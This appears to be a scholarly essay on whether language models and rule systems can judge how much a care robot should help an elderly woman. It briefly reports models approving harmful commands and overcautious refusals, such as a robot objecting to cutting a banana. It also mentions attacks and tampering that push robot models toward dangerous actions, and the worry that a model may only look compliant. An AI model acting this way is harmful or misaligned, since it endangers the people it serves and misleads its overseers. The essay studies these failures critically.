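The simplest arrangement uses the model to choose from a list. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a widely used version called SayCan. The designer writes down each action the robot can take. The model calculates how likely those words are to follow a description of the scene and the request, and the robot multiplies that by its own chance of carrying out the action:

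score = *p*(words of the action | description) × *p*(success | state of the robot)

Suppose Mrs Brandt is stuck on a button. The model gives "fasten the button" a probability of 0.5, "ask whether she wants help" 0.3 and "wait" 0.2. The robot can fasten only 40% of buttons, but it can always ask or wait. Multiplying each probability by the robot's chance of success gives scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the robot asks. If engineers fit a hand that can fasten 90% of buttons, fastening scores 0.45 and the robot goes ahead without asking, even though her wishes haven't changed. The formula combines what usually follows in text with what the hardware can do, and it takes her wishes into account only if the description mentions them.

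Newer models plan a task and monitor its progress. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model, released in July 2026, that watches video, talks to people and breaks a task into steps. It delegates each movement to a second model, which turns images and words into motor commands, and it checks whether each step has worked before starting the next.

A model can also check an action that something else has proposed. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave a vision-language model an image, a description of the situation, an instruction and a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. The model had to report whether the instruction broke any principle. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from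 2024, flagged the fire hazard, cited the rule and suggested turning off the stove first.

Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to program a rule written in English. A language model can now apply such a rule directly, without anyone having to define "undressed" by adding up garments. However, a SLEEC checker can work through every combination of conditions in a small set of rules, while nobody can test a language model on every sentence Mrs Brandt might say to it.

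### Delphi

Delphi was an early bottom-up attempt to get moral verdicts from a language model. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's rude", based on the annotations it had learned from. Added details could change the verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong.

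It would be hard to write rules by hand that cover such variations. But Delphi was trained to predict what annotators would think of a sentence, and "reminding a woman to take her pill" leaves out nearly everything that matters about Mrs Brandt's case. Someone has to decide what goes into the sentence before Delphi can judge it.

### Constitutions written by machine

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated most of their constitutions automatically, starting with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator drew the altered scene. The model then generated good and bad instructions for that scene and wrote a rule against the bad ones. To merge thousands of rules into one constitution, the researchers added a rule only if it covered something new and did not conflict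 with the others.

They also had a model amend the rules. The model generated a case where obeying a rule would be a mistake, then rewrote the rule to allow for it. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amendment added the idea of minimising harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. Many of its cases come from hospital injury reports. In one, a 68-year-old woman who cannot reach the top shelf of her closet is about to stand on a kitchen chair. The results below, from March 2025, are all for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the last column, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, to imitate a model that someone had tampered with.

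| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results in the last row. In ordinary use, the longest constitution improved agreement by about four points, and a two-line one did slightly better. Even the four-point gain may be overstated, because without a constitution the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which the researchers admit is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. More amendments did not always help, since agreement using Asimov's laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5% after ten rounds.

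The long constitution resists tampering much better, which is an advantage in a home because Vanderelst and Winfield showed that changing a single line of code can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. But the constitution is as long as a short novel. Neither Mrs Brandt nor her nurse will read it, although Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before anyone relies on it.

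The rules themselves are less useful for deciding how much to help. One generated constitution requires the robot to get consent before performing any action, so it would have to ask about every button. Another of its rules calls for reminders "when appropriate", which leaves the robot to decide whether a reminder about the pill is appropriate. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting a constitution takes common sense. A robot that misapplied the rule in the same way might class Mrs Brandt as fragile and refuse to let her carry her own tea.

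ASIMOV's yes-or-no question also cannot separate enough help from too much, since "Hold the cloth for her" and "fasten the buttons for her" could both pass as acceptable. To test the amount of help, testers would describe a scene and have the model choose a level of help, from waiting to fastening the button. They would then change one fact at a time, such as a taxi waiting outside or Mrs Brandt having said that she likes to dress herself, and check whether the choice moved in the right direction. Sermanet and colleagues accept that what counts as desirable varies between individuals, so the testers would also need to judge the model's choices against Mrs Brandt's own answers rather than the majority view of strangers.

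### Seeing a danger and choosing what to do about it

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025. In one of their cases, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and say how serious it would be. It then judges whether a proposed action, in this case telling the grandmother at once, would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

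The three models named the right danger in 92.3% of the written cases on average. They were worse at judging actions, with best scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for how serious the remaining danger would be. The 74% is respectable, because guessing among four answers would give about 25% and the researchers had left out actions that were obviously safe or unsafe. But the lower figures are more relevant to a care robot, because deciding how much to help someone mostly means predicting what the help will do.

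The models also did worse with video than with text. Recognition of risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40 for GPT-5, and by a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matters because whoever wrote "the boy has a pill in his mouth" had already noticed the pill, whereas a robot in the room has to notice it among the toys, the cushions and the grandmother's knitting.

The models also did not reliably stay within the limits of the robot's body. When Jindal and colleagues gave them rules, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and had them point to suitable objects in a picture, the models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Every model did better with more time to reason before answering. The small, fast models, which suit a robot that has to react at once, generally scored lower than the large ones.

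Google's newer robot model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, still has difficulty judging how far a task has progressed. It watched videos of tasks and sorted each frame into one of five levels of progress, from just started to nearly finished. It was right 57.4% of the time, which Hansen and Xu report is better than earlier and competing models. It was much better at finding the moment when something important happens, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. A robot with these abilities might notice when a button goes through its hole but often misjudge how far Mrs Brandt has got with it. Graded help depends on judging her progress, because the robot has to tell slow progress from none.

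Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. Asking for help would be valuable in care, provided the model can be unsure about what a person wants as well as whether the robot can do the job. For now, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official model description, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. Putting it in charge of Mrs Brandt's medicine would almost certainly break that condition.

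### What models assume about disabled people

A robot that knows about someone's disability can help them more suitably, but this knowledge can also trigger prejudice. Azeem and colleagues used SayCan's method to test this in two models, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and Mistral 7B from 2023. They gave each model sentences such as "I need help to cook dinner" and a choice of two people to ask, who differed only in a label such as "blind" or "able-bodied", and measured which person it favoured.

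When GPT-3.5 had to choose whom a robot should ask for help with a heavy box, the probability of picking the nondisabled person was on average 0.98 higher than that of picking the disabled one. For cooking dinner, the gap was 0.67. Whether the disability affected the task almost never made a difference, so even deaf people were less likely to be asked to help cook. When the robot offered help with luggage in a hotel lobby, GPT-3.5 instead favoured disabled guests by 0.97. It treated disabled people as people who receive help but don't give it. It also suggested that the robot's face should show sadness on meeting someone paralysed and pity on meeting someone blind.

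This is close to what Ghosh and colleagues mean by ableist paternalism, and it could affect how the robot helps with the shirt. If the description sent to the model begins "82-year-old woman, weak grip, mild memory loss", the model may favour more help before she has touched a button. Some of that extra help could be justified, since a weak grip makes buttons harder to fasten. A designer could measure each label's effect by running the same scene with and without it. If "mild memory loss" alone moves the robot from waiting to fastening, the model is giving that label too much weight.

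Word choice also matters. GPT-3.5 expressed low trust in a workmate described as "mute", a term many people find offensive, but not in one described as "nonspeaking". The robot's behaviour might therefore depend on who typed in the profile, since a nurse and an elderly cousin might use different words.

These results come from old models that had to complete a sentence and could not answer that the label was irrelevant. Mistral 7B's results also often showed the opposite bias, favoring disabled people as the ones to ask to cook and carry. The experiment shows that a label can change who gets help, but it doesn't establish a bias that all language models share. Developers therefore need to test for this effect in each model they use.

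Azeem and colleagues also tested whether models would approve harmful requests. They wrote 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary chores for comparison, and had the models rate how feasible each task was and, in one version, judge whether it was acceptable. The models came from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Llama and Mistral families (Desmarais, 2025, *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn*). Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that the models overwhelmingly approved taking away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared that to having a leg broken.

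The study first appeared in June 2024 and in a journal in 2025, so the failures it found are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its standard is strict, because one bad approval makes a model unsafe, but that is reasonable for a robot that can injure people. However, the researchers count a wrongly refused chore as safe. That doesn't hold in care, where a robot that refuses to fetch a walking frame can leave someone stranded in the bathroom. Banning the robot from moving the frame would not work either, because Mrs Brandt may want it out of the way once she has sat down. The robot has to recognise that moving it away while she is standing at the sink would be cruel.

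### Right answers, sound reasons and matching conduct

Most moral tests of language models compare the model's answers with people's. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, published in August, argue that this covers only half of what moral competence requires. They separate two problems:

- The value problem is to predict the judgements a population would make. For a question *q* and a population *π*, the model should match *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the share of people who would give each judgement *j*.
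- The norm problem is to reach a judgement *j* and a justification *r* for it, where *r* correctly applies the principles of some moral theory *T* to the features of the case that matter.

A model can solve either problem without solving the other. Suppose 70% of nurses would accept Mrs Brandt's refusal. A model that accepts it in 70% of its answers matches the nurses' rate of acceptance, even if it gives no reasons. Another model might argue without error from a duty to protect life and still reach a conclusion that most of the nurses reject.

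Kierans and colleagues find that researchers often test the first problem and report on the second. Many use questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which measure what people care about, such as preventing harm. But people who care about harm can still disagree about what to do. Someone who adds up the harms to everyone affected may want the nurse to be told, while someone who thinks that using or overriding a person is wrong in itself may not. Both would score highly on the questionnaire. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test has a similar limit because it compares verdicts.

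Tests that examine a model's reasons also have problems. According to Kierans and colleagues, a 2026 review by Snoswell and colleagues found that these tests usually check whether the reasons are consistent or free of invented facts, or have people rate them, but do not test whether the reasons support the decision. One benchmark, MoReBench, gives points for each expected consideration and adjusts for length, so a model can score well with a short answer that mentions the right considerations without weighing them.

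A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a robot may not act on the verdict even when the model's reasons are good. Suppose it is right to keep quiet when Mrs Brandt skips a vitamin tablet. A model might reach this verdict because vitamins are cheap, in which case it would also keep quiet about a cheap heart drug. Another model might explain well why her privacy matters, while the robot tells the nurse anyway because its planning software lists the untaken tablet as an unfinished task.

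*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' choices change when they have to act. It put 12 models in the role of androids in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The models saw screenshots and dialogue, kept a memory of the story and chose what to do next, for example when a father becomes violent towards his child. Nine of the 12 made significantly different choices in the game than when they read a bare description of the same dilemma.

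In a separate set of written dilemmas, GPT-4.1's answers depended heavily on the details. It always sacrificed an android to save a human or to get information that could save one. When the model had to shoot the android to get the information, it agreed only 5.1% of the time. Many people would be reluctant to do this too, so the low rate isn't obviously a mistake. But anyone who had seen only the first two results would have predicted the third wrongly.

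Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.631 out of 1 for avoiding harm to humans without extended reasoning and 0.586 with it. ABHBench appeared in November 2026, but the models it tested, which also include GPT-4o and o3, are at least a year older. The scores also depend on contestable ratings. Li and colleagues rate shooting an android for information as good for avoiding harm, because the information would protect people. The benchmark's story, a thriller about android rebels, is also very different from helping someone in their bedroom in the morning. Even so, the shift between reading and acting is a good reason not to approve a care robot based on a questionnaire.

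Language models can also amplify people's biases in moral decisions, according to work by Cheung and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite. People tend, for example, to judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing. A robot with an exaggerated version of this bias might watch Mrs Brandt struggle for far too long, or stay silent about a dangerous missed dose, because it rated doing nothing as safer. GPT-3.5's assumptions about disabled people would instead lead to too much help, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel out.

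### The case for using them anyway

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, accepts that language models have no moral understanding but argues that they may be good enough without it. He would assess a system by whether it reliably behaves as a decent person would, responds to the details of the case, accepts correction and gives reasons that people can assess. He proposes ten criteria based on this standard and illustrates them with ChatGPT-4o's handling of dilemmas for a self-driving bus. This leaves open whether such a system exercises judgement, though Mrs Brandt may not much care if the robot treats her well.

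This is a strong argument, particularly when the alternative is one of the simpler systems. Feedback control would treat Mrs Brandt's refusal as an error to correct, and MedEthEx cannot tell a patient that a rumour is false. A language model can respond to details that no programmer listed in advance. If Mrs Brandt mentions that the pill made her dizzy yesterday, it can suggest that she might like to ask the nurse about it.

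The argument depends heavily on "reliably". Brophy's demonstrations show that ChatGPT-4o could handle some written cases, but they don't measure how often it would go wrong over a year of daily use. He also concedes that a model may construct its reasons after deciding, and proposes judging them as public justifications rather than as accounts of how it decided. That may be enough for reviewing a single decision, but it is less useful for predicting the next one, which her family would want to do before leaving her alone with the robot.

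Brophy doubts that written rules can supervise a language model. He thinks the model may learn to look compliant, and that a rigid system could not keep up with a far more capable one. These worries apply to a supervisor that has to evaluate the model's reasoning, but much less to a rule that freezes the arm whenever Mrs Brandt says "stop". That rule works however capable the model is, as long as the robot hears her.

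A second model can also check the first model's commands. Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving situations in which attackers had got a robot's model to issue a dangerous command, and passed the commands to a separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught all seven when the researchers had it reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real, and the equivalent of five without those prompts. Seven cases are very few, and a command to drive into a pedestrian is easier to recognise as wrong than a command to give one reminder too many. Researchers at King's College London and their co-authors warn that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in caregiving.

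### The refused pill as a prompt

Suppose Mrs Brandt's robot sends a model this message: "An 82-year-old woman with mild memory loss has refused her morning pill. Should I accept this, remind her again or tell the nurse?" A good model might suggest that the robot say, "Your pill from this morning is still in the box. Would you like it now, or would you rather leave it?" This is probably better than any of the three options in the question.

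But the suggestion assumes that the pill is still in the box, which the description doesn't mention. If she took it at breakfast and the robot didn't notice, the reminder could lead her to take a second dose. The model would also lack several other facts.

| Missing fact | Who or what could supply it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether today's pill is still there | A sensor in the pillbox | She may be right that she took it |
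| What the drug is, and when a missed dose becomes dangerous | Her doctor or pharmacist | A vitamin can wait until tomorrow, but some drugs cannot |
| Her exact words | The robot's microphone | "Not with my coffee" is a delay, not a refusal |
| What she has agreed the nurse may know | Mrs Brandt, in advance | The robot might have no permission to report her |
| Whether she has refused before this week | The robot's log | Repeated refusals may point to a side effect |
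| Whether she understands the choice today | A conversation, with the nurse if in doubt | Her refusal may rest on a mistake |

Someone could add most of these facts to the prompt, and doing so would probably improve the answer more than a longer constitution would. The last one, however, isn't in any database. The model could help by talking to her, but it would then be judging her competence from a few sentences, with the words "memory loss" already in its description of her.

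When a fact is missing, a language model can still answer confidently based on what is typical. The typical 82-year-old in its training text may be frailer and more forgetful than Mrs Brandt. A designer could make the model list each fact it used and its source, and have ordinary software block any message to the nurse that relies on a guess. The designer should also change the facts one at a time and rerun the case. If the model gives the harmlessness of a vitamin as its reason for keeping quiet, but still keeps quiet when the designer replaces the vitamin with a heart drug, its decision did not depend on that reason.

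## Following a rule and judging a case

A designer who tests a robot by changing one fact at a time has to know which facts to change. On Tuesday, Mrs Brandt fumbles with her third button for two minutes, humming, and the robot should leave her to it. On Thursday, she fumbles with the same button for as long, but her sister's funeral is at eleven and the car is early, so the robot should offer to help. The designer can add the exception "unless she has to leave soon", but this gives the wrong result when she is leaving to see the physiotherapist, who has asked her to practise her buttons first. It also doesn't cover a morning when she has nowhere to go but slept badly and would welcome help. The designer can easily write an exception for each of these cases, but only once somebody has thought of it.

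People who doubt that a robot could judge how much help is right often say that a good carer uses judgement, while a robot only follows rules. They mean that the carer sees which details of a situation matter, notices when a rule doesn't fit, and acts for the right reasons. Philosophers have turned these claims into separate arguments, and an engineer might answer one without answering the others.

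### Why the exceptions never seem to run out

Right action is codifiable if somebody could write a finite set of rules for it that anyone could follow without further judgement. Aristotle doubted this was possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception. Philosophers call this ability to judge cases practical wisdom, or *phronesis*.

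McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, turned this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because she sees that the situation requires it.
2. If a set of rules captured what she knows, applying the rules mechanically would always give the answer she would give.
3. However subtle the rules are, cases will turn up in which the mechanical answer strikes her as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.
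4. Therefore no set of rules captures what she knows.

The argument depends mostly on the prediction that such cases will always turn up, which McDowell supports mainly by saying that codification should look implausible to "an unprejudiced eye". Codification does look implausible for Mrs Brandt's mornings, but failing to finish a list doesn't prove that the list has no end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparison with grammar, where a speaker may simply "see" that a sentence is wrong even if rules govern the language.

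McDowell puts more effort into attacking the assumption behind this reply, that anyone who goes on consistently from case to case must be following some rule, stated or not. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to add 2 writes the correct series up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both what the teacher meant and what the pupil did next, so no finite record of good answers guarantees that the next one will be good. McDowell thinks people agree on how to go on, in arithmetic as much as in kindness, because they share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of what resembles what.

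That last point weakens the argument as a case against machines, since a pocket calculator adds 2 correctly. McDowell could answer that the calculator counts as adding only because people use its output that way. Misselhorn similarly thinks care robots are moral agents only against a background of human moral practice. Even on these views, the robot can fasten the button at the right moment.

McDowell's remarks about attention are more troublesome for a designer. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. She knows about both the party and the friend's trouble, and she acts as she does because the trouble stands out for her. He adds that for a virtuous person, the competing consideration is sometimes silenced instead of outweighed. If Mrs Brandt starts to cry over the shirt because it belonged to her late husband, the fact that breakfast is getting cold is no reason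 at all to hurry her. A program that adds up scores would normally give breakfast a small number and subtract it. The programmer could set that number to zero for such occasions, but the robot would still have to recognise when one was happening.

### Reasons that change sides

Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, the view's leading defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, bases it on holism about reasons, the idea that a consideration which favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another and count against it in a third. Mrs Brandt's struggle with a button is usually a reason to help her, but if she is practising for the physiotherapist, it is a reason not to help.

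This matters to a programmer because it affects how much the program has to account for. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts could bear on whether to help. If each fact always pulled in the same direction with the same strength, the programmer would need 20 weights. If each pair of facts could also affect the decision jointly, that would add 190 more. If every combination could matter in its own way, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, combinations to consider. A robot that helped Mrs Brandt dress once a day would take about 2,870 years to encounter them all, even if none repeated.

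Holism doesn't show that the worst case is the real one. Generalists, who defend principles, reply that what a reason favours may change in a regular way. "A struggle favours helping, unless she is practising, in which case it favours waiting" is holistic and fits on one line of a SLEEC rule. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That may be a serious objection to a moral theory, but someone programming a robot for one bedroom could accept an accidental principle as long as it kept holding there.

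Generalists also argue that nobody could learn to judge new cases wisely unless a finite number of considerations worked in regular ways. Some philosophers reply that moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can still fail in completely new ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If that is right about people, it gives little reason to trust a robot's judgment in unusual situations.

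*Uncodifiability* also has a weaker meaning. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the thesis that nobody can "finitely or reasonably" detail the exceptions to moral principles. The word "reasonably" matters because a finite list can still be far too long for anyone to write or check. This thesis is much easier to believe than McDowell's, and designers only need to worry about this weaker version.

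### Is dressing a small enough domain?

Misselhorn replies that even if nobody can build a general moral problem solver, a partial system of principles may be enough for a machine that works in one domain, such as a care robot.

The assumption that dressing is a limited domain is doubtful. The robot can only wait, ask, hold the cloth or fasten the button, but the facts that could affect its choice are not limited to dressing. A funeral, a dead husband's shirt, a rash under the collar or a neighbour waiting in the hall could each change what it should do. Still, having few actions limits the damage. If the robot's worst mistake is to fasten a button too early, rules that work on most mornings may be good enough, and it can ask on the others. But it has to recognise those other mornings, which takes the part of judgement that the rules were supposed to replace.

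Misselhorn criticises the Andersons' learned principle for being applied rigidly, whatever the user's needs and values. Her design is a "moral avatar" of the user. The robot starts with a fixed list of values that matter in care, presents the user with invented scenarios, and works out from the user's choices how they rank those values. It keeps adjusting the ranking while living with the user, who can overrule it at any time. This would fit Mrs Brandt better than a principle drawn from ethicists' verdicts. But a profile that ranks independence above comfort still doesn't settle what to do on the morning of the funeral. Misselhorn also intends the avatar for people who are frail but not cognitively impaired, so Mrs Brandt might not qualify.

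### Learned models and the missing rulebook

McDowell's argument that explicit codes fail may seem not to apply to a language model, which has no list of exceptions to complete. His description of how people learn even sounds a little like training. A teacher shows the pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, without stating a universal principle, and the pupil goes on to new cases unaided. If McDowell is right about codes, that is a reason to prefer machines that learn from cases.

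A trained model is still a program, and therefore a finite code, but McDowell's argument doesn't rule it out. He said nobody could write down the principles, and the billions of numbers inside a trained model are not principles that anybody could state or use as premises.

It does give a reason to be careful with a language model. McDowell's pupil succeeds against a background of common human nature. A model has only what people have written from within that background, so it may pick up the examples and still go on differently. It could judge well on a thousand mornings and strangely on the next, just as the pupil's series was correct up to 1000. Nobody seriously worries about this with an experienced carer, but the worry is reasonable with a model. McDowell allows that knowledge of a physical mechanism can give good scientific grounds for predicting behaviour. Engineers can inspect a model's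 inner workings, as Wittgenstein's teacher could not inspect the pupil's, although the methods for understanding them are imperfect.

Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, define practical wisdom as a power that nobody can turn into a program, and they discuss machine learning as well as hand-written code. On that definition, no robot will ever have practical wisdom. But the definition doesn't establish that a robot needs practical wisdom to help someone with a shirt. Groff and Symons also acknowledge that their view commits its defenders to a metaphysics in which some powers are more than regular sequences of events. Readers who reject that metaphysics can reject the conclusion too.

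There is little evidence on whether learned models can pick out what matters in a situation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Nearly all gave the model a case in which somebody had already highlighted the morally relevant features. Only one supplied a raw stream of information from which the model had to extract them, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. Only five used anything other than text. A model that does well on such tests has shown that it can take a funeral into account once somebody mentions it, but not that it would notice the black dress on the chair, as a good carer would.

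### Doing the right thing for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. They were looking for an objection that would not lapse as the technology improved. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they thought earlier objections were too contingent. One of their arguments starts from uncodifiability. The other still applies if machines make moral decisions as well as people do:

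1. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of what it does. This requires an attitude, such as a belief about what counts as a reason, or finding that the consideration keeps coming to mind.
2. A machine has no such attitudes.
3. A machine therefore never acts for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what a good person would do.
4. There is a serious moral objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.

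Purves and colleagues support the last step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules of war without being moved by any moral consideration. Most people would be uneasy about deploying either of them, even if neither broke a rule. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine's much lower rate of mistakes could outweigh this objection.

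Whether machines lack the relevant attitudes is disputed, but the inference from soldiers to machines is easier to doubt. The racist soldier acts for a bad reason, whereas a machine, on this account, acts for no reason at all. The sociopathic soldier is a closer match, but some of the unease about him surely comes from what he might do when the rules are unclear. It is hard to know how much unease would remain if that danger were gone.

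Purves and colleagues compare ordinary landmines with imaginary ones that can tell soldiers from civilians. They count the ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement, but the imaginary mine is open to an objection that the ordinary one isn't, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. A robot that decides when to help with a shirt button also makes a choice, whereas a button hook, like an ordinary mine, makes none. The objection therefore applies to the robot too, but with much less force, because fastening a button too soon does far less harm than killing someone.

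Motives matter in care, though. Imagine two carers who both stand back for two minutes while Mrs Brandt works at a button. One is reading her phone, and the other knows that Mrs Brandt is proud of dressing herself. If Mrs Brandt found out about the phone, she would complain that the carer didn't care about her, and that the waiting had nothing to do with what she wanted, because the carer would have stood there just the same on the morning of the funeral.

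A robot could avoid the first complaint if its waiting depended on her wishes. A designer could check this by changing her wishes in a test, so this part of acting for the right reasons is a kind of reliability. If Purves and colleagues are right about machines, the second complaint would remain however well the robot learned to choose, because it still wouldn't be waiting out of care for her.

### A learner that acts on reasons

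In her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz tries to build the checkable part into a machine. Her simulated agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent also risks knocking people off the bridge as it crosses.

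The agent represents its reasons as default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. If *D* means that somebody is in the water and *B* that somebody is on the bridge, the rules are:

- *D* → rescue the person in the water
- *B* → do not push the person off the bridge

An ordering determines which obligation comes first when the agent can't meet both. The agent may start without a rule about rescue and carry its parcel past a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rule. It can learn the ordering in the same way. Separate parts of the software then carry out the obligations, with one blocking forbidden moves and another trained to perform rescues. In early tests, the agent learned such reasons from feedback on cases and acted on the obligations they implied.

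Mrs Brandt's robot could start with the rule "she is struggling → offer help". When it interrupts her practice, she tells it off, and it adds a higher-priority rule, "she is practising → wait". This is an attractive answer to uncodifiability because nobody has to finish the code. The rules grow as long as somebody keeps correcting them, and each correction stays readable. But the robot still has to recognise when she is practising.

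The design doesn't ensure that the agent's reasons are good. In the thesis's illustration, an agent that ranks rescue first decides to push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz describes this as arguably sound reasoning, but many people would disagree. The agent takes its priorities from the judge, which in these experiments was a module that followed rules. The tests therefore show that a learner can recover reasons somebody has already codified, but not yet what happens when the judge is a tired person whose verdicts vary from day to day.

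### Sparrow's case against moral machines

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, begins with Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do no more, the father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they keep treating him, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of ethics experts extremely accurately, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow. Nobody would say the same of a man who used an app to calculate compound interest or trusted a good mechanic about his engine.

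Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by saying that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone competent can do a sum on Adam's behalf, but if he comes to regret letting his father die, the remorse will be about his own decision, whoever advised him. From this he argues:

1. A decision is a moral decision *for* someone only if it makes sense to suppose that they could feel remorse about it.
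2. This makes sense only for a being whose life guilt could blight, and whose face and body could show the difference between real remorse and a pretence.
3. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
4. Machines therefore cannot be ethical or act ethically.

Sparrow makes a similar argument about moral advice, which he says people take seriously partly because of the life of the person giving it. The same sentence can therefore be profound from one speaker and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks it can be neither wise nor foolish, and its advice is worth about as much as a book's.

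Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is so distressed that he cannot decide and has thought of tossing a coin. He asks Hal what someone with his values would do, knowing that the responsibility stays with him. This request seems much less shallow, which suggests that readers objected partly to how casually Adam handed the matter over in the original example. Gogoshin also points out that somebody might think about a message on a tea towel and take it seriously. These replies work better against Sparrow's view of advice than against his claim about remorse, because Hal only advises and Adam still decides.

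Gogoshin suggests that an agent might detect what matters morally and be moved by it without being able to feel remorse. This is possible, but Gogoshin has no example of such an agent. A better reply is that even if all of Sparrow's premises are true, one robot can still be much better than another at choosing when to leave Mrs Brandt alone. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and convey more or less respect for people. His argument is about who made the decision, and he concludes that the designers or users are responsible for what the machine does.

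Most mornings don't involve a dilemma. Gogoshin observes that everyday moral failures come more often from impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention than from not knowing what is right. A carer who does up the shirt because she is late for her next client probably knows that she should wait. It isn't obvious that a robot would be more prone to such failures.

### Competence in parts

The Andersons separate doing the right thing from being responsible for it. In their view, a machine can perform the right action and cite the principle that justifies it, even if it lacks the free will or intentions that would make it blameworthy when it goes wrong. On this view, Sparrow and Purves and colleagues are mostly right about machines, but their points don't defeat machine ethics. Somebody else then has to take the blame when a machine goes wrong.

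Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide the subject further. They take moral competence to consist of five abilities:

- having a system of norms;
- having a vocabulary for them;
- recognising and evaluating violations, perhaps with some emotion;
- making decisions that the norms guide;
- communicating about all this, for instance by explaining or apologising.

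A machine, like a person, can have some of these abilities without the others, and can have each to a different degree. Young children, for example, can notice that someone has broken a rule long before they can follow it when making their own plans.

In their account, norms have no fixed order of importance, because which norms apply and how they rank depends on the place, the time of day and people's roles. That comes close to particularism, but they draw the opposite conclusion about machines. They thought the AI of 2015 could already master norms to some extent if designers restricted it to a manageable setting, such as home care for older people.

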